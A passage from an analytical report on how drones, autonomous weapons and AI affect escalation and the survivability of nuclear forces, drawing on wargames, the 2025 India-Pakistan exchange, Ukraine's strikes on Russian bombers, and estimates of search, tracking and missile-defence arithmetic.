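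The game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that an ally may not see replacing crewed forces with machines as a weaker commitment. Both could be true if allies care mainly about whether effective weapons remain in place, while an opponent considers whether Americans would die. The game could not establish this explanation, and RAND calls the study exploratory.

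Players also found a substitute for the tripwire, showing resolve by raising or lowering the autonomy of their weapons. Letting a weapon fire without further orders makes a threat more believable because it removes a leader's chance to back down. But a rival may not be able to see this signal, whereas a garrison is much easier to observe and much harder to move. Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from outside, and that a technician can change the software in minutes.

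### Losing a drone without retaliating

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed wargames to test whether the absence of a crew explains such differences in response.

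He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same crisis. Katunia, a fictional country, had used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

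All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. One participant summed up his team's view: "We are not going to war over a Predator." These teams moved patrols further from the border, condemned Katunia at the United Nations, raised alert levels or flew a show of force.

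Anger played some part, as one officer's remark that "the gloves are off" suggests. But the teams mostly discussed practical matters, such as how to prevent the next attack and avoid looking weak. Teams that lost a drone worried about their country's reputation more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, but they thought a strike would kill Katunians over a replaceable machine and provoke a response. Even the teams that lost a crew tried to limit the damage, and one chose to hit a single missile site from outside Katunian airspace.

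The result is unlikely to be chance, even with only seven teams. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the teams were going to choose strikes anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3 per cent, that those three were the ones that had lost a crew. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if teams that lost a drone chose strikes 40 per cent of the time, all four would decline in 13 per cent of experiments.

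To test the result on a larger group, Lin-Greenberg gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers and asked them to choose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so the difference does not depend only on the pilot's death.

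The studies' results may not hold in a real crisis. All the officers were American, no opposing team could respond, and civilian leaders, who would make the decision, might give more weight to public opinion. The drone was also unarmed and old. A government with few drones, or one that had lost many in a week, might react differently. Lin-Greenberg also acknowledges, and showed in another wargame, that a rival may shoot down drones more often if doing so carries little risk of retaliation.

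Real cases fit the pattern only roughly. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, and President Donald Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack, but Trump had also approved air strikes, which he cancelled at the last moment. When North Korea shot down a crewed American reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States sent a large naval force but did not strike.

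### When machines attack

Lin-Greenberg's games concern the side that loses a drone. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a 2026 project with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, instead examined the position of a government that drones have attacked. The project included interviews, an off-the-record workshop in Washington and scenario exercises.

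In one exercise, participants considered an imaginary attack in the Baltic region by large numbers of AI-enabled drones, and ranked possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They judged a nuclear explosion designed to disable the drones with an electromagnetic pulse to be highly escalatory and politically unacceptable over NATO territory. The organisers concluded that escalation would depend on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, and that using AI would not in itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold.

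This ranking is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because people made it in a workshop, without the pressure of a real attack, and there was no matching version in which the drones had no AI. The conclusion about casualties is better supported, because other studies reached it by different methods. Before the RAND game, Wong and her colleagues had wondered whether machines might destroy each other without anyone caring, but she recalled that "the first time humans were killed, that really raised the temperature".

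Deaths therefore seem to matter more than the kind of weapon that causes them. A country can lose drones on patrol over empty sea without much danger of war, but a drone attack on a barracks is an attack on soldiers, and it might look more callous because the attacker risked nobody. Militaries that station machines among their own troops would lose much of the benefit, since an attack on the machines would also kill people.

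### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The first large exchange of drones between nuclear-armed states followed an April 2025 attack in which gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The table is based on the two governments' accounts, which contradict each other on many points.

| Date | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
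| 7 May | Struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure | Said it shot down five Indian aircraft |
| 8 May | Used attack drones against air-defence radars, including one at Lahore | Said it shot down 25 Indian drones; India accused it of having sent drones and missiles at military targets in 15 places overnight |
| Night of 8–9 May | Said that 300 to 400 drones had entered its airspace at 36 places | Denied the attack |
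| 10 May | Struck air bases with missiles | Attacked Indian bases with missiles and drones; the two sides agreed to stop that afternoon |

Neither side sent ground troops or warships to attack the other. For two days after the air battle of 7 May, drones let both governments keep fighting without risking more pilots. Neither treated the shooting down of its drones as a reason for a much larger attack, which fits Lin-Greenberg's findings.

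Even so, the fighting escalated beyond drones. On 10 May both sides fired missiles at air bases, some linked to nuclear forces. Matt Korda of SIPRI said that these strikes, together with disinformation from third parties, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis" (ThePrint, *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*, 2025). The drones may have contributed to the missile strikes by attacking radars, which makes it easier for missiles to get through, and by revealing where air defences were. They may also have given diplomats time they needed. The public record does not show which effect was larger.

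In the previous crisis, in February 2019, Indian aircraft bombed a site in Pakistan. Pakistan responded with its own air raid, captured an Indian pilot and returned him two days later. Both countries used crewed aircraft almost exclusively, and the crisis ended sooner and after far fewer strikes than the one in 2025. Returning the pilot also let Pakistan show restraint, which it could not have done with a wrecked drone.

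But India's opening strikes in 2025 were much larger than in 2019, so the wider fighting may have had nothing to do with drones. American diplomats also pressed both sides to stop in each crisis. These two crises are too few and too different to isolate the effect of drones. The 2025 exchange also provides little evidence about autonomy, because people controlled most of the drones or set their targets before launch, and leaders had hours between rounds to decide. India's AI-supported air-defence network, Akashteer, is a partial exception. Kreps notes that the army deployed it in 2024 before fully writing the procedures for its use.

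### Escalation at machine speed

In the RAND game, the speed of autonomous weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. Altmann and Sauer describe how this might happen between two swarms patrolling close to each other in a crisis, before anyone has decided to start a war. Each swarm is programmed to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because the side that waits may lose its weapons. Software in one swarm mistakes sunlight glinting off an aircraft in the other for a rocket flame. That swarm evades or fires, and the other responds. Both sides are reacting to real shots by the time a commander hears of it.

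Neither government could test in advance how the two swarms would interact, since neither would give the other its software. Altmann and Sauer argue that the results would so be unpredictable even if each swarm worked as its designers intended. Their examples come from commerce. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. One program set its price just below its rival's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's. Neither rule was absurd on its own, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent each round. At that rate, a price of $50 reaches $23.7 million in about 55 rounds.

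The same arithmetic applies to weapons. Suppose one swarm returns as many shots as it receives and the other returns 1.27 times as many. After 20 rounds, a single shot has grown to a volley of about 120. At two seconds a round, this takes 40 seconds. Pilots in Iraq once waited five minutes for permission to fire, which is long enough for 150 rounds. Small drones would run out of ammunition long before the 150th round, so both swarms would probably be lost.

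How a government or commander responds to losing a drone swarm depends on what the swarm was protecting and who was near it. If two swarms destroy each other over open water, Lin-Greenberg's games suggest that both governments could accept the loss. If a swarm was guarding an aircraft carrier or an invasion fleet, its loss exposes thousands of people, and the commander may feel compelled to attack before the enemy does. Michael Horowitz says in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can help a country win faster but can also make it lose faster, and he considers the effect of conventional autonomy on crisis stability a potentially large risk.

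The evidence for this danger is thin. No two autonomous swarms have met in battle. Automated weapons have made fatal mistakes, as when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet in 2003, but the forces they hit were on the same side and did not return fire. The RAND result comes from a single game, with no comparison game in which people made the same decisions more slowly. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, listed deep uncertainty about the effects of military AI among their most important findings. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, call for controlled and repeated wargames for the same reason.

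### Can rules of engagement prevent it?

Militaries already use weapons that react automatically, faster than people can. The Phalanx gun on American warships, which *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) discusses, shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they hit. Its task is narrow, since it does not attack the ship that launched the missile. Commanders could restrict a swarm in the same way, letting it evade and shoot down incoming weapons but requiring a human order for anything more.

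In the earlier example, suppose the first swarm returns only half as many shots as it receives. Each round then shrinks the fighting by more than a third, and the exchange dies out even if the other side keeps returning 1.27 times as many. One government can therefore stop this kind of spiral without an agreement. It loses more drones in the exchange, but those losses are easier to accept when the drones are cheap and nobody is aboard. The restraint is fragile, though. If the first swarm's sensors count every shot as two, it fires twice as often as intended, and the fighting grows again.

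Keeping swarms apart would also help. Two swarms flying towards each other, each at 150 kilometres an hour, would meet in ten minutes if they started 50 kilometres apart, which is enough time for a commander to call a superior. If they started five kilometres apart, they would meet in one minute. But the Taiwan Strait is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and a navy trying to blockade the island or land troops there could not keep its distance.

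Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), gives a reason to expect some restraint even without a treaty, which is that leaders want to control escalation and militaries want weapons that work, so neither wants a swarm that might start a war by accident. Similarly, in one of the futures in the Atlantic Council's project, military AI requires no dramatic change to rules of engagement.

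Altmann and Sauer are less optimistic because each side's rules depend on what it expects of the other. They quote Bob Work, who as US deputy secretary of defence in 2016 said that America would not let machines decide to kill, but might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines". If one side believes it will lose the battle by waiting for a human order, it will be tempted to let its machines act without one. They also doubt that governments would agree to keep swarms apart, because that would sacrifice too much military capability.

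That objection is strongest in a war that has already begun. In a crisis, neither side has yet accepted the losses that fighting would bring, and a side gives up little by agreeing not to fire first if its drones are replaceable. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea. It would create a forum for sharing information about deployed systems that use machine learning. Neither side could use the forum to check the other's software, but officers could use it to contact each other when two patrols collide.

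## Finding and destroying nuclear forces

A government that lost its nuclear retaliatory forces would need years to rebuild them. To destroy them in one strike, an attacker would have to find them, track them until its weapons arrived, hit them, and shoot down any surviving missiles that were launched. AI could help with each step, but it could also help the defender hide its forces.

Missile silos are the easiest targets to find because they don't move, and very accurate weapons can destroy them despite their concrete protection. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that a tenfold gain in accuracy lets an attacker use a warhead a thousand times less powerful. They estimate that an attack on American silos might then kill 10,000 to 40,000 people instead of one to seven million, which could make an attacker more willing to consider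 such an attack. But they expect the gain in accuracy to come from better navigation sensors, not from AI. AI matters more for forces that move, namely missile submarines and missiles on lorries.

### How many warheads would get through

The number of warheads that reach their targets in retaliation is

arsenal × share that survives the first strike × share that gets past missile defences.

Suppose a first strike destroys 95 per cent of a force, and defences then intercept 20 per cent of the warheads the victim launches. A state with 1,000 warheads has 50 left, and 40 of them arrive. A state with 60 warheads has three left, and about two arrive. The table keeps interception at 20 per cent and varies the success of the first strike.

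| Warheads before the attack | Arriving if 73% are destroyed | Arriving if 95% are destroyed | Arriving if 99% are destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 620 (about China's total) | 134 | 25 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 217 | 40 | 8 |

Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, recalls a near-consensus during the Cold War that warheads in the tens or low hundreds could destroy a society. By that standard, a state that loses 95 per cent of its warheads can still deter an attacker if it started with 1,000, but probably not if it started with 60. Most of the worry therefore concerns small arsenals, and SIPRI gives North Korea, India and Pakistan as examples.

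Averages make small arsenals look weaker than they are. If each of the 60 warheads independently has a 4 per cent chance of arriving, there is only a 9 per cent chance that none does. Few leaders would accept those odds in peacetime, but a leader who already expects a nuclear attack in a crisis might, because better counterforce lowers the loss from striking first relative to waiting.

The United States and Russia are much further from this danger. According to Rethink Priorities' 2019 analysis *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?*, about 990 to 1,500 American warheads would survive a Russian first strike, and about 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American one.

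### Missiles on lorries

A mobile launcher survives by moving before the attacker's weapon lands. Suppose a satellite detects a launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour. After 15 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within 15 kilometres, an area of about 707 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is about 79 square kilometres, because cutting the delay to a third cuts the area to a ninth.

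If a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, it covers about 28 square kilometres. An attacker would need at least 25 warheads per launcher after a 15-minute delay, and at least three after a five-minute delay. Destroying 100 launchers would take at least 2,500 warheads after the longer delay and 300 after the shorter one. Launchers confined to roads would be easier to hit.

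A state with enough warheads could attack mobile launchers without tracking them closely. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American system of radar satellites could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently, but still concluded that the missiles might not survive because the American arsenal was so large.

Conventional weapons destroy a much smaller area, so they need better tracking. Software can shorten the time between a satellite's pass and an order to fire, but not the missile's flight. An attacker can compensate for the flight time by sending the missile new target positions on the way, or by giving it software that recognises a launcher once the missile arrives. Cheap drones could also search for the launcher. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and watches a strip one kilometre wide searches 100 square kilometres an hour,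 so ten could search the 79 square kilometres in about five minutes. But they would already have to be nearby, over defended territory.

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that such conventional attacks could threaten nuclear forces without the attacker using nuclear weapons. A leader unwilling to order a nuclear first strike might still order a conventional one.

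The attacker also needs enough satellites. Cameras in orbit need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have over land about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that cameras could have observed all four at once in less than 1 per cent of hours. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it used to be too expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could produce detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

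Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small ones for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each small satellite can survey about a hundredth of the area that one of the large ones would have covered. At that ratio, 2,100 small satellites would match the 21 large ones for $10 billion to $21 billion, between a third and a half of the price. Other satellites can locate launchers or their command posts by their radio transmissions, if the signals are distinctive. Together these satellites would produce far more data than people could examine, so the attacker would need AI to analyse it.

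### How errors multiply

Lorries and buses vastly outnumber missile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software that wrongly labelled 0.01 per cent of other vehicles as launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one.

Merging data from several sensors can eliminate most false targets, but only if the sensors make unrelated mistakes. If a second sensor wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the 100 false targets, one remains. A decoy with the right shape, heat and radio signals could fool both sensors.

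The attacker also has to track and hit the launchers it finds. If it finds 90 per cent of the launchers, keeps track of 90 per cent of those and hits 90 per cent of the ones it is tracking, it destroys 73 per cent of the total (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To destroy 95 per cent, it would have to succeed about 98.3 per cent of the time at each step. Even then, its chance of destroying all the launchers in a force of 20 would be only 36 per cent.

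These calculations treat the odds of destroying each launcher as independent, but one unexpected condition could spoil the whole attack. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force experiment in which target-recognition software performed well until the testers changed the viewing angle. Its accuracy then fell to about 25 per cent, while it reported 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved greatly since that test, which took place in 2021 or earlier. But states seldom practise all their wartime tricks in peacetime, so an attacker can't train its software on the ones they hold back or be sure how well it would cope with them.

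A disarming first strike has to work the first time, whereas forces in a conventional war can learn from failure. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused American Patriot batteries, and engineers had to modify the Patriot software 11 times.

### Missile submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than lorries because light and radar barely penetrate seawater. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a deliberately easy search. Ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in three million square kilometres of sea near the enemy's coast. Each missile submarine stays in its own area of 600,000 square kilometres. The Americans know the boundaries and send two hunters into each area. The hunters move at ten kilometres an hour, always detect a submarine within ten kilometres,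 never raise a false alarm and meet no opposition.

Each hunter sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide, or 200 square kilometres an hour, so two hunters need about 63 days to cover their area once. A moving missile submarine may enter water they have already searched, so the chance of finding it after t days is 1 − e^(−t/63), or about 61 per cent after 60 days. The chance of finding all five by then is 0.61 to the fifth power, or a little under 10 per cent, and it rises to only about three-quarters after 180 days.

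Searching for Russian and Chinese submarines in this way would occupy 20 attack submarines. The US Navy had 50 in 2022 and would also need them for the rest of the war. Stefanick concludes that the most plausible method is for attack submarines to follow missile submarines continuously, beginning in peacetime. Russia and China can make this difficult by checking whether their submarines are being followed and by defending the waters near their bases.

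Cheap underwater drones might improve the odds. Doubling the number of attack submarines in the search to 20 would raise the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days to about 45 per cent. A drone that detects submarines within one kilometre and moves at five kilometres an hour searches a twentieth as fast as an attack submarine, so 200 drones on patrol could do the work of ten attack submarines. That is a modest number for a factory to build, but the drones would operate in waters full of mines and enemy patrols. A drone that found a submarine would also have to report it without giving itself away, and a slow drone couldn't follow it.

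Following a submarine is harder than finding one. American missile submarines patrol the open ocean, and Stefanick estimates that tracking one across ten million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones. They would have to be stationed ten kilometres apart, which he considers a generous estimate of how far they could signal covertly.

Other ways of detecting submarines have similar limits. Radar satellites might detect the surface waves of a shallow, fast submarine, but only if operators already knew where to look. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves. Very sensitive magnetic sensors might one day detect a submarine from five kilometres away. American missile submarines can patrol anywhere in an area of almost 300 million square kilometres and stay within range of Russia, so scanning that area once a day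 would take about 10,000 aircraft carrying such sensors. The sensors would be more useful in a narrow passage such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines.

AI can pick out faint submarine sounds better than older software, especially when engineers combine it with knowledge of how sound travels through the ocean. But more sensitive software produces more false alarms, and a search in a noisy sea can involve millions of decisions an hour. Stefanick expects AI to help the submarine's owner more than the hunter, because the owner can record its home waters continuously and train its software on the recordings. The owner can also use AI to make more convincing decoys.

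China's missile submarines are less certain to survive. Wu (2011) judged in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces* that the Type 094 was noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. Chinese sources say that newer versions are quieter, and Stefanick thinks China has good reason to improve them further and probably has the skills to do so. In a war over Taiwan, American submarines would hunt Chinese attack submarines in the same waters and might endanger the missile submarines by accident. Chinese leaders might not be able to tell that hunt from an attempt to disarm China.

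### Missile defence

A defence that could not stop a full-scale attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11. If 50 warheads survived, 39 would face no interceptor, but if only three survived, the United States could engage them all. The share that gets through therefore rises with the number of survivors, which makes small arsenals even weaker than the table suggests.

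These interceptors hit warheads in space, where lightweight decoys travel as fast as the warheads. AI could help tell them apart, although the defender may never have seen the enemy's decoys.

Interceptors in orbit could attack a missile earlier, while its engines are still burning and before it releases any decoys. President Trump's Golden Dome programme includes such weapons. Their main problem is distance. An interceptor that averages four kilometres a second and has two minutes to reach the missile must start within 480 kilometres. Because satellites constantly circle the Earth, keeping one that close to any given launch site takes about 700 interceptors spread evenly around the globe. If a faster-burning missile leaves only one minute, the number rises to about 2,800. Stopping ten missiles launched together would take ten times as many.

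This rough estimate agrees with CSIS's *What Can 24 Satellites Do for U.S. Missile Defense?*, which finds that even a region as small as North Korea would require hundreds or thousands of satellites. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) also finds that burn time is a key factor in the size and cost of such a system, and adds that the government would have to keep replacing satellites as they fell out of orbit. If each lasted five years, a system of 700 would need 140 new ones a year.

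Better software could save a few seconds in detecting the launch and choosing an interceptor, which matters when only 120 seconds are available. But it would not reduce the distance the interceptor has to travel, and the enemy can cancel the time saved by building a missile that burns faster.

### A new era of counterforce?

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. They argue that technology is undermining the two main ways to protect an arsenal, hiding it and hardening it, and that a force that is safe today may not be safe in 20 years. This would explain why nuclear-armed states still compete so intensely, although deterrence is supposed to make them secure. Lieber and Press advise the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and not to reduce its arsenal.

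Glaser's article introduces a set of papers on the same question, including those by Fetter and Sankaran and by Stefanick. The collection suggests that the United States has "poor and declining" prospects of escaping mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

The two sides of this debate disagree mainly about what happens after a country improves its weapons. Better sensors look decisive against a force that stays as it is, but the force's owner can build more launchers, move them more often, deploy decoys or jam the sensors. Many of these steps are cheaper than the satellites they defeat. New technology also protects the systems needed for retaliation. Fetter and Sankaran suggest replacing a handful of large warning and communication satellites with hundreds of small ones, which an enemy would find much harder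 to destroy.

Glaser has the stronger case for rich states with large arsenals. A country that can make thousands of decoys and still deter with 40 surviving warheads has a much easier task than an attacker who must find nearly every warhead. Glaser's case is weaker for North Korea, which has few warheads, little money and a small territory. Both sides could be right about the forces they know best. SIPRI also takes a middle position, expecting large, varied arsenals to stay relatively secure while smaller ones may become more vulnerable.

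The disagreement matters most for China, because its arsenal lies between these extremes and it can afford to respond. The same technology might threaten China's forces in one decade but not in the next.

Glaser's conclusion is most likely to hold when the rivals have similar technology. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction. A big enough lead might let one state analyse its rival's movements, design weapons and defeat decoys faster than the rival could react. A state can also deploy software faster than submarines, so it might gain a lead before its rival noticed. But it would still have to build the satellites and missiles, which takes years and is hard to conceal.

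### Deception and the limits of computing

The RAND study by Burdette and colleagues, which recommended large numbers of cheap weapons, also advises the American military to make more use of deception. Commanders have always tried to mislead their enemies, but often haphazardly, relying on talented amateurs. According to ScienceBlog's summary, the RAND team expects AI to plan deception continuously. The software would move decoys, send false radio messages, time real movements for gaps between satellite passes, and sometimes reveal a real unit to add to the confusion. Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal called such systems "fog of war machines" in War on the Rocks in 2019.

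Decoys could protect launchers by multiplying the targets an attacker must strike. If a state has 20 launchers and nine convincing decoys for each, the attacker must strike all 200 vehicles to be sure of hitting every launcher. If it can strike only 50, it will hit about five real launchers.

A state can also make its launchers look like ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was developing a long-range missile that would fit inside an ordinary-looking lorry. According to Fetter and Sankaran, even the best satellite images could not have distinguished the lorry from hundreds of thousands of other lorries.

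Deception has drawbacks. Real launchers travel with guards and support vehicles, so software trained on years of images may recognize a decoy that lacks them. Countries with few good roads have fewer places to send decoys. A state must also persuade its rivals that enough of its weapons would survive, which is harder if it hides everything about them.

The RAND team also describes information fusion, the merging of data from many sensors into one picture, as NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every case quickly. If sensors detect 20 vehicles at one moment and 20 at the next, software can match the two sets in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, but a known method finds the best match without trying them all. With three or more moments, no known method always finds the best match quickly. RAND concludes that no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time.

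That conclusion is weaker than it was when RAND published the study in January 2026. Many computer scientists then believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by finding a faster method. Fusion is still NP-hard, and whether such problems have truly fast solutions, a question known as P versus NP, is still open. But there is now less reason to assume that the hardest cases must take exponential time.

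The practical effect is probably small. A faster method can still be far too slow. If the number of steps fell from 2^1,000 to 2^100, a computer that did a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. The result for 3-SAT may not carry over to fusion either, since translating one problem into the other can make it much larger. In any case, military software looks for a good answer rather than a perfect one, and it could often find one quickly already before October.

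RAND's argument from missing information is stronger, and the refutation doesn't affect it. Suppose two identical lorries, one carrying a missile, enter a tunnel where the crews may move the missile from one to the other. If no sensor recorded what happened inside, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the right lorry, however powerful its computer. It can improve those odds only by collecting more information, such as a spy's report or a radio signal. AI may help there too, by noticing clues that people overlook in what has been collected.

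### Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and bombers

No state has tried to disarm a major nuclear power. The closest events are Ukraine's conventional attacks on parts of Russia's nuclear forces.

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, and days later attacked another near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Russia uses these radars to detect incoming nuclear missiles. A Ukrainian official said they also helped Russia monitor Ukrainian drones and missiles. American officials disputed this and told Ukraine they were concerned. Since 2020, Russia's published policy has allowed nuclear use in response to attacks on sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation, and the radars were arguably such sites.

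Ukraine had been attacking Russian bomber bases with long-range drones since 2022, but Operation Spider's Web, on 1 June 2025, was a much larger attack. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that it used 117 drones, which had been hidden in trucks, and hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. The bombers were part of Russia's nuclear force, but they were also an ordinary military target, because Russia had been using the same types to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine.

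AI played a limited part in Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers. According to Ukraine's security service, the SBU, pilots in Ukraine steered the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks, and software took over if a drone lost its connection. The SBU reportedly trained the software on old Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum. Nobody has published how many drones needed the software. Ukrainian agents spent a year and a half preparing the operation. The targets were easy to find because the bombers stood in the open on airfields that anyone could examine in commercial satellite images. The operation is good evidence that cheap drones can destroy unprotected nuclear aircraft, but almost no evidence that AI can find hidden missiles.

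Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and there was no public sign of a higher nuclear alert. Peace talks in Istanbul went ahead the next day. President Putin told President Trump that Russia would have to respond, and on 6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine. It called this retaliation, although it had launched attacks of similar size before. Satellite images showed that it also moved some bombers to more distant bases. Russia had already revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024, after the radar strikes, to mention drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead to nuclear use.

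Russia showed restraint because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the loss of a radar did not mean that a nuclear attack was coming. Russia also had other radars, and its silos, mobile launchers and submarines were unharmed. If the United States had hit the same radar during a crisis, Russian officers would have had much more reason to see it as the start of a first strike. The episode shows that a nuclear-armed state can tolerate attacks on its nuclear forces when it doesn't fear being disarmed, but not what a state with 60 warheads and a nuclear-armed enemy would do.

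### Why a mistaken fear matters

Leaders act on what they believe about their forces, since they can't test whether those forces would survive. Suppose a first strike would destroy 20 per cent of the warheads of the state with 60, but its generals believe it would destroy 95 per cent. If the state launched before the attack landed, 48 warheads would get past the defences, compared with 38 if it waited. The generals expect only two to get through if they wait, so they think waiting would mean 46 fewer warheads getting through, when the real difference is about ten. Their mistake makes a false alarm far more dangerous, because it gives them more reason to launch before an attack lands.

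The attacker can also be wrong. Suppose a government attacks 60 warheads because its software estimates its own accuracy in identifying targets at 90 per cent. The government expects six warheads to survive, but if the true figure is 25 per cent, as in the Air Force experiment, 45 survive.

These mistakes are hard to correct. The United States could not easily prove that it has no secret way of tracking Chinese launchers. If it did have one, revealing it would let China find a countermeasure. Planners who know that rivals keep such secrets tend to assume the worst. A government might even encourage such fears. Fetter and Sankaran describe how a state could disable one part of an enemy's defences with a cyberattack and then claim, truthfully or not, that it could do the same to the enemy's nuclear weapons.

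Better surveillance can also make dispersal more dangerous. A state that thinks its enemy is watching the gates of its missile bases may worry that sending the launchers out will provoke an attack before they have scattered. The enemy may think that the start of dispersal is its last chance to strike.

A state that fears its nuclear forces are vulnerable doesn't always strike first. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018), China for several decades had only a rudimentary nuclear force with limited ability to survive an attack, and some Chinese strategists still feared that the United States could destroy all of it. China did not strike first. It kept most of its warheads in storage and responded more slowly, with better missiles, submarines and, later, a larger arsenal.

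China's decades of restraint may not be a reliable guide, because China had few ways to respond quickly and a frightened government now has more. Horowitz (2026) expects states that doubt they could retaliate to be more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. States confident that their forces would survive a first strike have less reason to hurry.

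## AI advice and warning during a crisis

Leaders who fear for their nuclear forces still have to estimate the probability that an attack is coming. This is the p in Schelling's inequality, and if it is high enough, striking first looks better than waiting. Software with no connection to nuclear weapons can raise or lower p. A navy's system for tracking ships, or a headquarters' system for listing targets, also supplies part of the information a president receives in a crisis.

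### How a conventional system can change p

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are close to war, and one of them uses decision-support software to track the other's army. The software shows missile launchers leaving their bases and rates the chance of an attack within six hours as high. It then lists three responses, the first of which is a conventional strike on the launchers.

Each part of this display can mislead. The map may be accurate but omit that the same launchers left their bases during last year's exercise. SIPRI warns that layout and wording can push people towards escalatory conclusions even when the software recommends nothing. The list of responses narrows the discussion from the start. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that commanders under pressure will receive AI-generated lists of options that leave out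 creative solutions. One such solution might be a private offer through a third country.

Forecasting an adversary's actions is probably the weakest part of AI warning. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws, but it has to infer intentions from behaviour, and launchers leave their bases both to prepare an attack and to hide from one. The Soviet Union had this problem in the early 1980s, when its intelligence service, the KGB, ran a programme called RYaN to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. The programme used a computer model to compare the two sides' strength, and KGB officers abroad watched for lit windows in government buildings. Moscow had asked for alarming reports, so officers sent them even though many did not believe them, and a better computer would not have corrected those reports.

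Leaders can easily misread even a good forecast. Suppose that in a tense week they put p at 0.01. The software raises an alert in 90 per cent of the weeks when the rival is preparing to attack, and in 10 per cent of the weeks when it isn't. Out of 1,000 such weeks, the software would raise an alert in nine of the ten with real preparations and in 99 of the 990 without. Only nine of the 108 alerts are real, so p after an alert should be about 0.08. A leader who hears that the system is "90 per cent accurate" may put p at 0.9 instead, which is above all three thresholds in the earlier examples of the inequality (0.8, 0.3 and 0.125), while 0.08 is below them all.

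Several alerts can make the mistake worse if they come from the same data:

| Alerts received | p if all the tools use one satellite feed | p if each tool has its own evidence |
|---|---|---|
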